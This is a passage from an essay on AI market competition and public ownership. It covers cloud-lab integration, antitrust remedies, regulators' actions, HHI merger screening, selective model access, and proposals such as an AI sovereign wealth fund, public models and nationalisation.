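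The legal outcome would therefore depend on the source of the hypothetical developer's $1 billion. Nobody can sue over a scarcity rent on an early chip lease, and competition law exists partly to protect innovation profit. Prosecutors could challenge a monopoly rent only if the developer did something to exclude rivals, such as paying software makers not to support them. A developer whose customers stay because rewriting their software is inconvenient has market power but has broken no law.

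### What antitrust law misses

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman call for rules that apply before anyone breaks the law. They look at chips, clouds, models and applications together and worry most about companies that operate in several of these layers.

Suppose a cloud company spends $3 on the computing for a million tokens and charges an independent lab $6 for it. Every lab also spends $2 per million tokens on other costs, so the independent lab has to charge at least $8 to break even. The cloud company's own model costs it only $5, so it can charge $7, take every customer and still make a profit.

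Narechania and Sitaraman explain why American law offers little help to the independent lab. Selling below cost to drive out rivals can be illegal, but the cloud company sells above cost, and a court would also ask whether it could later recoup any losses. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint from internet providers that bought their lines from AT&T, reasoning that a company with no duty to sell to its competitors has no duty to leave them a workable margin. Some lower courts have ordered monopolists to share an "essential facility" that rivals can't duplicate, but the Supreme Court has never adopted that doctrine.

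The cloud company earns $3 on every million tokens that the lab sells and only $2 when it sells its own at $7, so it isn't obvious that it would squeeze the lab. The squeeze makes sense only if it protects something else, for example by stopping the lab from growing large enough to build its own data centres. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge this objection but think AI may be one of the exceptions. Their examples come mostly from neighbouring markets. In 2019 Amazon launched a database service based on MongoDB's open-source product, and in 2023 Microsoft reportedly threatened to cut off search data to rivals that used it to train their own AI.

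### Remedies for each source of income

| Source of the return | Matching remedy | Cost if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips and cloud capacity | Equal access, published prices | Suppliers have less reason to build more |
| Customers who can't easily leave | Portable records, common interfaces | Engineering work, smaller discounts for new customers |
| Data that rivals can't get | Limits on exclusive deals | Owners earn less from collecting data |
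| Natural monopoly | Regulated prices | Slower progress, protection for the incumbent |
| Innovation | None | A monopoly hardens while authorities wait |

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest requiring chip designers and manufacturers to treat customers equally while chips are scarce. They cite a 2023 report that Nvidia preferred not to give large allocations to companies trying to compete with it. A rule against such favouritism would keep the market open to newcomers, but it wouldn't increase the supply of chips. If buyers want 150 chips at the current price and Nvidia has 100, it can fill two thirds of each order, which rewards buyers who order more than they need, or raise the price for everyone, which increases its scarcity rent.

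Charging everyone the same price for computing wouldn't stop the squeeze in the cloud example either. If the cloud company charged its own model division $6, the division would lose $1 per million tokens at a price of $7, but the cloud division would gain $3. A regulator would have to check that the price of the tokens covered the price of the computing and the model division's other costs. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer to separate the businesses, as American law did in 1906 when it barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. A separate model company would pay $6 for computing like everyone else and charge at least $8, and regulators could easily see whether a cloud company owned a model.

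Separation has a major drawback if integration is what makes a company a strong competitor. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models, and Goldstein and Salib point out that its chips challenge Nvidia's near-monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman would leave chips and clouds together for now, because the technical benefits of combining them may be real. But a strict separation of clouds from models could have blocked Amazon's early investment in Anthropic, which helped finance a strong competitor to OpenAI.

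Making it easier to switch providers is a cheaper remedy for lock-in. Narechania and Sitaraman would have labs adopt a common interface, so that a program written for OpenAI's models could also query Google's, much as telephone customers can take their numbers to a new provider. Many programs can already switch models fairly easily, so the greater need is to move the information that an assistant has accumulated. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026), a study from a European policy institute, discusses making dominant AI platforms give users a complete, machine-readable export of their conversations.

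Suppose it costs a company $30,000 to rebuild its records and routines in another assistant, and the company plans three years ahead. Its supplier can charge up to $10,000 a year more than an equally good rival before switching would save the company money. If a data-export rule cuts the cost of moving to $6,000, the supplier can charge at most $2,000 a year more. Labs would then offer smaller discounts to new customers, since they could earn less from them later.

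Limits on exclusive data deals would change little at present, because publishers such as News Corp have sold the same content to several labs. Küsters and Kullas consider data less worrying than computing and advise authorities to keep monitoring exclusive deals. Exclusive data may matter more in specialised uses. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine a cancer diagnosis program whose maker has data that no competitor can match, and so can charge more and invest less in accuracy. They suggest requiring competitors to train a shared model while each keeps its own data, an approach known as federated learning. This would achieve little if Goldstein and Salib are right that user data hardly matters, and if the data is valuable, sharing its benefits would weaken each company's reason to collect it.

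Price regulation suits a natural monopoly whose costs change slowly. The single firm in the earlier example breaks even at $3 per million tokens, with $2 covering running costs and $1 repaying the $1 billion it spent on training. A regulator that allowed an 8 percent return on the training cost would set the price at $3.08. If training became six times as efficient in a year, a newcomer could match the model for $167 million and charge about $2.18 with the same return. Customers would either switch to the newcomer, which would make the regulation unnecessary, or overpay because the regulator had kept the newcomer out. A price cap would also be an odd fit for frontier labs today. Anthropic was still making an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026, so a regulator that let it recover all its costs would have had to approve higher prices.

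### Whether to act now

Goldstein and Salib advise doing "nothing, at least for now", even if AI models turn out to be a natural monopoly. A utility regulator has to decide what quality a company must deliver, which is hard when even the experts disagree about what will work. Goldstein and Salib also see a contradiction in the antimonopoly programme, since price regulation manages a monopoly while public competitors and open access try to break it up. *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, published on the competition law blog Truth on the Market, supports their caution on the ground that lasting market power and proven harm to competition have yet to appear.

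Narechania and Sitaraman answer this kind of argument with the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments know too little to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, the industry is strong enough to resist. They add that regulation can help innovation, because investors avoid start-ups that a dominant platform could copy or crush. Stucke and Ezrachi take a similar view of timing in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*. Many competition officials have told them that their agencies missed or underestimated the forces that let companies such as Google and Meta become dominant, and later fines and lawsuits have not restored competition.

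The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they concentrate on different layers of the AI industry. Goldstein and Salib confine their argument to models and deliberately leave out vertical integration. They concede that chips and clouds look substantially more concentrated than models, and they take no position on the future of those markets. Narechania and Sitaraman's strongest proposals concern the cloud, so a government could leave model prices alone and still regulate access to computing.

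The evidence since 2024 supports that combination. Narechania and Sitaraman wrote that the industry's basic structure was relatively stable. That has held up well for chips, where Nvidia still dominates, but badly for models, where Küsters and Kullas found more competition than they had predicted two years earlier.

The OECD warns of mistakes in both directions, since early action may hamper innovation and late action may come after a few firms have become entrenched. A simple calculation shows why the answer can differ from one remedy to another. A rule is worth adopting if

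p × B > C

where p is the chance that the market would otherwise become locked up, B is the harm the rule would then prevent, and C is its cost. Suppose a locked-up market would cost customers $50 billion a year. An export rule that costs $1 billion a year and prevents half of that harm is worth having if p is above 4 percent. Price regulation that prevents all of it, but costs $30 billion a year in slower progress, needs p to be above 60 percent. The figures are invented, but someone who thinks a monopoly is unlikely could still support the export rule.

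By the same calculation, waiting to intervene does little harm while models compete and an authority can still act later. It does more harm where companies are now signing contracts that will last a decade or longer, as they are for computing.

### What authorities have done

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, reported on three partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had gained shares of revenue or profit, some rights to be consulted, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' clouds. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for labs to switch clouds and for other developers to get computing power and engineers,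 but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC also opened a broader investigation of Microsoft. According to Küsters and Kullas, it was examining Microsoft's bundling of office software with cloud services and whether the company had cut back its own AI research after partnering with OpenAI. If Microsoft did cut back, it has since resumed that work, releasing seven models of its own in June 2026. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority dropped its review of the partnership in March 2025 because it found Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

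The most important court ruling came in a case about search. The US Justice Department sued Google in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and won in 2024. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, its browser or its Gemini app. He also ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. But he refused to make Google sell its browser, partly because generative AI had brought new, well-funded competition. The Justice Department had earlier asked the court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic, then dropped the request because it feared unintended effects on AI.

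The case supports both sides of the argument about timing. New technology did more to challenge Google in those five years than the lawsuit did, as Goldstein and Salib would expect. But Google could have used exclusive deals to give Gemini the same advantage its search engine had, and the ruling prevented that while the market for chatbots was still young. Küsters and Kullas think investigations lasting three to five years don't suit AI markets, and propose monthly market assessments and faster reviews of major partnerships.

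Microsoft and OpenAI loosened Microsoft's exclusive rights without a court order. In April 2026 they revised their agreement so that OpenAI could offer its models and products on other platforms (陆, *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, 2026). *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported the change in July. By October OpenAI's models were available on all three large American clouds (Slashdot, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*, 2026).

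The change gave customers more choice, but it didn't reduce Microsoft's income from OpenAI. Microsoft received $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, or about $6 billion a quarter. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it received $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11 percent of its total revenue. That suggests exclusivity was not the main source of the income. OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and it needs the computing power no matter who resells its models.

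One exclusive arrangement also replaced another. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд* that Amazon finished paying for a $50 billion investment in OpenAI ahead of schedule, and that its cloud became the only outside provider for OpenAI Frontier, a platform for companies that use AI agents. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, which promised in April to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years. A separation rule or a limit on exclusive contracts would apply to deals like these, but a ban on high prices would not.

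European authorities have concentrated on companies that control how people reach AI services. In January 2026 the European Commission began to specify how Google must open Android features to rival AI services and share search data with competitors. In February it told Meta that it intended to make the company allow rival assistants on WhatsApp during its investigation. Britain's competition authority proposed in January letting publishers keep their articles out of Google's AI summaries while still appearing in its search results.

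The main American inquiry of 2026 appears to have a different purpose. *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) links it to fears that AI could seriously harm people. In September, Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the agency would probably demand information within weeks. Regulators can investigate dangerous products whether the companies earn rents or make losses.

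Some proposals go further than any authority has. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law journal article, recommends "compute neutrality", which includes amending American antitrust law, limiting deals with suppliers and requiring labs to disclose training results. Disclosure would let followers catch up sooner, but the labs would keep less of the innovation profit that pays for the research.

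### What an index above 1,800 means

American merger guidelines use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to decide which mergers deserve suspicion. Under the 2023 version, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the market above that level and raises the index by more than 100 points. The companies can then try to prove otherwise. A merger between firms with market shares of a and b percent raises the index by

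(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

In Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey of business customers, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration was at least 2,131. Google had 20 percent and Meta 9 percent, so a merger between them would have added 360 points and triggered the presumption that it would harm competition. If Anthropic, with 32 percent, had bought DeepSeek, with 1 percent, the merger would have added only 64 points, too few to trigger the presumption.

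The HHI threshold of 1,800 is used to screen mergers, so exceeding it doesn't prove harm. The business market for models was above 1,800 without any merger, and no law forbids that. Five equal firms score 2,000 even if they undercut each other every week. Under the previous guidelines, from 2010, the threshold was 2,500, so the same market would have counted as moderately concentrated. A merger that crosses the threshold can also help customers, for example if two struggling labs combine to challenge the leader.

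The index can miss harm, too. Suppose a company sells its own model and owns 10 percent of a rival lab. If it wins a customer worth $1 million a year in profit from that lab, it gains $1 million but loses $100,000 through its stake. Its incentive to compete for the customer is a tenth weaker, although the stake changes neither firm's market share nor the index. American law allows authorities to challenge purchases of minority stakes, and the 2023 guidelines discuss them separately. British law is narrower because a deal has to give the buyer at least material influence over the other company, and the question of control decided the Microsoft review. But authorities can sometimes look past a deal's form, as Britain did in 2024 when it treated Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff as a merger, which it then cleared.

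### Selective access to the strongest models

A lab can also shape competition by choosing who gets its best model. Anthropic released its Mythos models to a select group of companies, citing cybersecurity. The OECD describes this as a possible route to foreclosure, or shutting rivals out of something they need. It argues that early partnerships with large incumbents can create switching costs and give the chosen companies an undue advantage.

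Suppose two security firms compete for the same banks, and a lab has given only one of them access to a model that finds software flaws the other firm can't. The banks have good reason to choose the firm with the model and may stay with it after the other firm gets access. The lab may not have intended any of this. If it gave the model to everyone at once, attackers could search for the same flaws before anyone had fixed them. Large cloud and software companies are sensible early users because so many other businesses depend on their code, but they are also the companies most likely to be the lab's investors, suppliers and customers.

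The details of the programme are better evidence of the motive than the lab's stated reasons. A lab concerned with safety would admit a small security firm that met the same conditions as a large one, and would widen access once users had fixed the flaws. A lab seeking foreclosure might exclude qualified competitors of its investors, demand long contracts in return for access, or build its own security product with a model it called too dangerous for others. A safety programme can harm competition even without that intent, because small firms left out for six months would lose the same customers.

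American antitrust law would rarely stop a single lab from withholding its models, since a company can usually choose its customers and even the strongest lab has close rivals. An agreement among several labs to withhold models would face much closer scrutiny, because the law is stricter on deals between competitors. This scrutiny could discourage the cooperation that safety sometimes requires.

If the danger is real, labs should not be forced to serve everyone. A rule could instead require them to publish their conditions for access, apply them equally and let someone with no stake in the lab hear complaints. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest licensing users of powerful systems, so that only people with suitable training could use them, but they acknowledge that compliance costs could keep small firms out.

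## How each classification changes the case for public ownership

Taxes and regulation leave the labs privately owned. Some critics want public ownership, a term they use for quite different arrangements. The government could hold shares in private companies such as Anthropic. It could fund a public model or computing service that people use alongside private ones. Or it could nationalise a lab, buying or seizing all of it and running it. Government shareholdings would change who receives the income from AI but not what customers pay, whereas a public model would give customers an alternative to buy.

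### Half of every AI company

In June 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in their own shares. A sovereign wealth fund, which is a government-owned investment fund, would hold the shares.

*An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis by the American think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury, rather than hand over 50 existing shares. The company would get no money for the new shares, so if it is worth $200 billion, each old share would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion.

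A company would pay the tax only once if it never issued shares again. Whenever it sold shares or paid its staff with them, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose the fund already owns half of a lab worth $90 billion, and the lab needs $10 billion for a new model. Investors put in the $10 billion in return for 10 percent of the resulting $100 billion company. The fund gets another 10 percent without paying, which leaves 80 percent for the old shares. The private owners' half of those old shares falls from $45 billion to $40 billion, so raising $10 billion costs them $5 billion. Labs would have a strong reason to borrow instead, and to pay researchers in cash.

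The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A company just below $200 million would have a reason to stop growing, because its owners would lose half the company if it crossed the threshold. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) points out that Nvidia, Tesla and Dell would also have to pay. Companies would have to separate their AI business from everything else, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) expresses doubt that a large technology company could do so.

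*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* bases its $7 trillion estimate on June valuations, which implies companies worth about $14 trillion in total. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. Even if OpenAI was worth as much, the two would supply less than a quarter of the fund. Most of it would be shares in chip makers, cloud companies and other technology firms.

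Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. On $7 trillion that is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders said the money would come from dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. The fund's half of Anthropic would be worth $750 billion, and 5 percent of that is $37.5 billion. Private owners would receive the same dividends, so Anthropic would have to pay out $75 billion a year, more than seven times its annualized adjusted operating profit for the third quarter. Roll Call reports that the fund couldn't sell shares to make up the difference.

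The president would appoint a seven-person commission from lists that congressional leaders supply. The commission would vote the shares and choose directors for each company's board. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority. Sanders wants the public to be able to stop AI developments that could cause harm, and a tax would not give it that power.

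The bill justifies all this with the commons claim about training data, describing AI as a public resource that draws its value from "humanity's collective intelligence". *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans in a June survey supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to such a fund. Supporters often point to Alaska, whose fund has saved part of the state's oil revenue since 1976. The fund holds $91 billion and is paying each resident $1,200 in 2026. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute replies that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*).

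### Smaller stakes

AI companies have proposed milder versions. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes a similar proposal from Anthropic for national funds with stakes in AI. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a press report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea of leading AI companies each giving up 5 percent of their equity. At its listing value, 5 percent of Anthropic would be worth $75 billion. If the fund paid out a twentieth of that annually, every American would receive about $11 each year.

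The labs may have motives other than generosity. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that they want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that owns part of a lab has more reason to rescue it, although Sanders's bill would forbid using the fund for bailouts.

Ownership also weakens a regulator's independence, as Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, and DeHaven warn. A safety rule that cut a lab's value by $100 billion would cost the public $5 billion on a 5 percent stake and $50 billion on a 50 percent stake. The 21 percent corporate tax already gives the Treasury an interest in high profits, but it applies to every company, whereas holding shares in a few companies gives officials a special reason to favour them.

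Governments already buy stakes in companies. According to Schena, the Trump administration has made 30 such deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion, including Intel and U.S. Steel. No rule directs the income from these stakes to people who lose their jobs to AI. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that the deals concede the principle behind Sanders's bill, leaving only the question of which party uses the power. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes a £500 million fund for AI start-ups that Britain launched in 2026, and Chinese state venture funds that have invested in AI for more than a decade, often gaining some say in decisions. Both countries mostly pay for their shares, whereas Sanders's bill would take shares without payment.

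### Buying shares and taking them

The market price of Anthropic's shares already includes any rent that investors foresee, so a fund that buys them gets only the expected return for the risk. If a government borrows at 4 percent to buy shares with an expected return of 10 percent, the extra 6 percent compensates it for the risk of losses. On Anthropic's first day of trading, a holding worth $100 billion at the peak would have lost about $17 billion within hours.

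Buying shares can still make sense as insurance. Suppose the government taxes each person $1,000 to buy AI shares that will be worth $2,000 if AI takes many people's jobs and $160 if it doesn't. If both outcomes are equally likely, the expected return is 8 percent, which is ordinary for the risk, but workers receive the extra $1,000 when wages fall. This works only if labs and their suppliers keep the gains from automation. If competition forces them to pass the gains on to customers, jobs could disappear without the shares rising.

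If the government takes shares without payment, it captures the rent, but also the investors' normal return and the money they put in. In the five-lab race, each lab invests $10 billion, expects $11 billion back, and needs $10.8 billion to earn a normal return. If everyone knows that the government will take half the winner's shares, each lab expects $5.5 billion back and loses $4.5 billion on average. Labs would drop out until two were left.

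| What the government does | Each of five labs expects ($ billion) | Labs that enter | Government's net gain ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys half the winner at its market value | 1.0 | 5 | 0 |
| Pays half of every lab's spending for half its shares | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Taxes profits at 50%, with immediate refunds for spending | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Taxes profits at 50%, with nothing for losers | −3.5 | 3 | 22.5 |
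| Takes half the winner's shares | −4.5 | 2 | 27.5 |

The share levy raises the most money, but only because the example assumes that two labs would produce as valuable a model as five. If more attempts lead to a better model, the levy reduces the value it is meant to share, because fewer labs try.

The levy would do less damage if it came as a surprise after the race, since the labs would already have spent their money. Sanders's bill comes close to this for today's companies, but it would also apply to every later company that passes the threshold. Even a levy that Congress promised never to repeat would affect the next race. If investors thought there was a 4 percent chance of another levy, the fifth lab would drop out.

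### A share levy and a profits tax at the same rate

For an established company, half the shares and a permanent 50 percent tax on future profits are worth roughly the same, because each takes half of what the owners could otherwise expect. Neither lowers prices. They differ when a company invests, loses money or moves its profits.

Under a 50 percent profits tax with full refunds, the government pays for half of each new investment, while under a levy of the kind Sanders proposes, it takes half of the new shares and contributes nothing. The tax therefore burdens a growing lab less, but the public shares the lab's losses. The government would have paid around $14.5 billion in refunds on the 2025 losses of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would have owed nothing as a shareholder.

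Sanders's office argues that if AI companies lose value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but if the fund fell by half, so would the $1,000 payments, and people who had come to depend on them would bear part of the loss. The Congressional Research Service notes that investment booms from the canals of the 1830s to the internet companies of the 1990s ended in sharp falls.

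Shares capture foreign income better than a profits tax does. A lab that books its profits in a low-tax country pays less tax, but the fund still owns half of the foreign subsidiary through the parent company. An importing country can't take shares in a foreign lab this way, so a US fund doesn't reduce Britain's licence bill.

Shares also carry votes, and the fund would own half of every competing lab. It would gain nothing when one lab won a customer from another, and would lose money if the winner had cut its price. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating rivals, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the rule when every government director pursues the same goals. Under a profits tax, the Treasury would also gain from high prices, but it would have no shareholder votes with which to influence them.

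### Publicly run computers and models

Public provision doesn't require taking anything from investors. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) studied nine governments and found four approaches: buying from private firms, funding networks of universities, investing through state-linked companies, and running public services directly. The study comes from a Vanderbilt University group that favours public AI, and grew out of a conference that the Economic Security Project and Mozilla co-hosted.

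Buying from private firms is the quickest approach, but Sitaraman and Parek warn that it can strengthen dominant companies and let them extract monopoly rents from the state. India arranged access to more than 18,000 chips from ten bidders, who keep the chips and rent them to approved users at a discount for three years. At $2 per chip-hour, 18,000 chips would cost about $315 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing every five days in the second quarter of 2026. India gave priority to the lowest bids, which led to complaints about ageing chips.

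Britain put £500 million into the first stage of a network of university supercomputers. The designers of one, Dawn in Cambridge, chose Intel chips to avoid depending on Nvidia's software. Researchers have used the machines for climate, nuclear and medical work, but a new government cut the programme's funding after the 2024 election. Japan runs a computing service that is open to businesses as well as researchers. The United Arab Emirates and the United States have built public models for Arabic speakers and scientists, groups that commercial labs might neglect. Sitaraman and Parek judged it too early to say whether these projects could compete.

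Later evidence is mixed. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, finds that all the national models that governments or local groups trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier. About two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Some are still useful, though. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a public Swiss model, to translate confidential documents. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) credits Apertus with building local expertise and reducing dependence on foreign models, but not with making Switzerland self-sufficient. Apertus still cost money to run after its weights were published, so public computing centres and cloud companies in several countries pooled capacity to offer it free (Taipei Times, 2025).

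Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Airbus for AI* that public AI projects are too small and too scattered. A $30 million model or a $500 million data centre can't compete with the leading labs, and many publicly funded models go unused. They propose that countries such as Canada, Japan, France and Germany combine their efforts in one company, as European governments did with Airbus. The countries would train models together, and each would adapt and run its own version. Altman has said that OpenAI looked for public funding and found no interest before it turned to private investors.

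The proposed company would start with existing open models, because Tan and colleagues see no need for a $2 billion training run while good free models are available. A team of ten could build a first product in three months with about $150,000 of computing. It might not attract many users, though. Mistral, France's leading AI company, had less than 4 percent of the country's chatbot market in 2025. Tan and colleagues also warn against fixed national quotas and want a plan for closing the company if it fails. They don't resolve a weakness in the comparison with Airbus. An airliner can sell for decades, but a model can lose its premium within months, so governments would have to keep paying for new ones.

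Garicano and Saa-Requejo want a cheaper version, in which a coalition of middle-sized powers would fund an open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier to keep the market competitive. They think it is probably affordable. By the earlier estimate, a $167 million training run could match a year-old model that cost $1 billion to train. If experiments used the same share of computing as at Anthropic, the research behind that run would cost nearly $5 billion, though a follower could skip many of the failed experiments.

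One reader of Garicano and Saa-Requejo objected that if competition makes selling models unprofitable, Europe should let the labs compete and support the companies that build on their products. That is a good argument against a public model that has to make money, but one meant to limit prices can lose money and still be worth funding. Suppose the coalition's businesses spend $50 billion a year on AI, and a public model costing $3 billion a year would prevent a 20 percent price rise. The model would save them $10 billion a year if prices would otherwise rise, so its expected savings exceed its cost if the chance of that rise is above 30 percent.

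Free Chinese models already limit prices, so the public model is worth its cost only if those models disappear, become too weak or are ruled out on security grounds. Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max makes their disappearance more likely, but other companies still publish strong models. For now, a small team that could adapt an existing model and expand quickly looks like a better investment than a full training programme.

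### Taking over a whole lab

Nationalisation would give the state full control over safety, prices and access. The American constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so a takeover of Anthropic at its listing value would cost about $1.5 trillion. That price would include the rents investors expect, so the public would pay for them in full. The state would also take on more than $900 billion of computing commitments. Because Anthropic owns little equipment, most of what the state paid for would be models that go out of date and the work of staff who could leave for a rival. Governments that want control for safety reasons can get some of it through licensing and testing, for much less.

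### What each classification supports

If the surplus is a scarcity rent on chips, shares in the labs are the wrong asset for the public to own, because the labs pay that rent. Sanders's bill would cover Nvidia, but a windfall tax would target the rent more precisely. Public computing centres help only if they order chips before a shortage, because a government that buys during one pays the rent itself and lengthens the queue for chips.

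If labs earn monopoly rent, that is a reason to fund a public model rather than buy shares in the labs, because shares would give the public part of the money while customers kept paying too much. A cheap public model would help against a lab that overcharges for capability, but would do little for customers who can't easily switch. A true natural monopoly would be the best argument for nationalisation, because one public developer could train a single model and charge only the running cost. That argument is weak today because several labs are level at the frontier.

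If the returns are innovation profit, they support public ownership only where the government buys its shares early and bears its part of the losses from failures. Britain's fund does this on a small scale. A cash-flow tax produces the same result without officials choosing companies.

The commons claim about training data supports some public share in the income but doesn't show how large it should be. In the earlier Shapley examples, the data's share of a model's value ranged from 2 to 75 percent. The claim also doesn't explain why only Americans should collect the dividends, when the text came from people all over the world. The comparison with Alaska is also inexact because Alaska's fund replaces oil that the state is using up, whereas the books and forum answers are still there after training.

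If frontier models are public goods, governments should pay for training and publish the results where that is safe. They could also buy the right to publish a private model. The lab that spent $1 billion and expected $1.6 billion above running costs would lose nothing by selling that right for $1.6 billion. Public ownership of shares in AI companies would work against this policy, because a fund that pays dividends to the public loses income whenever one of its companies gives a model away.
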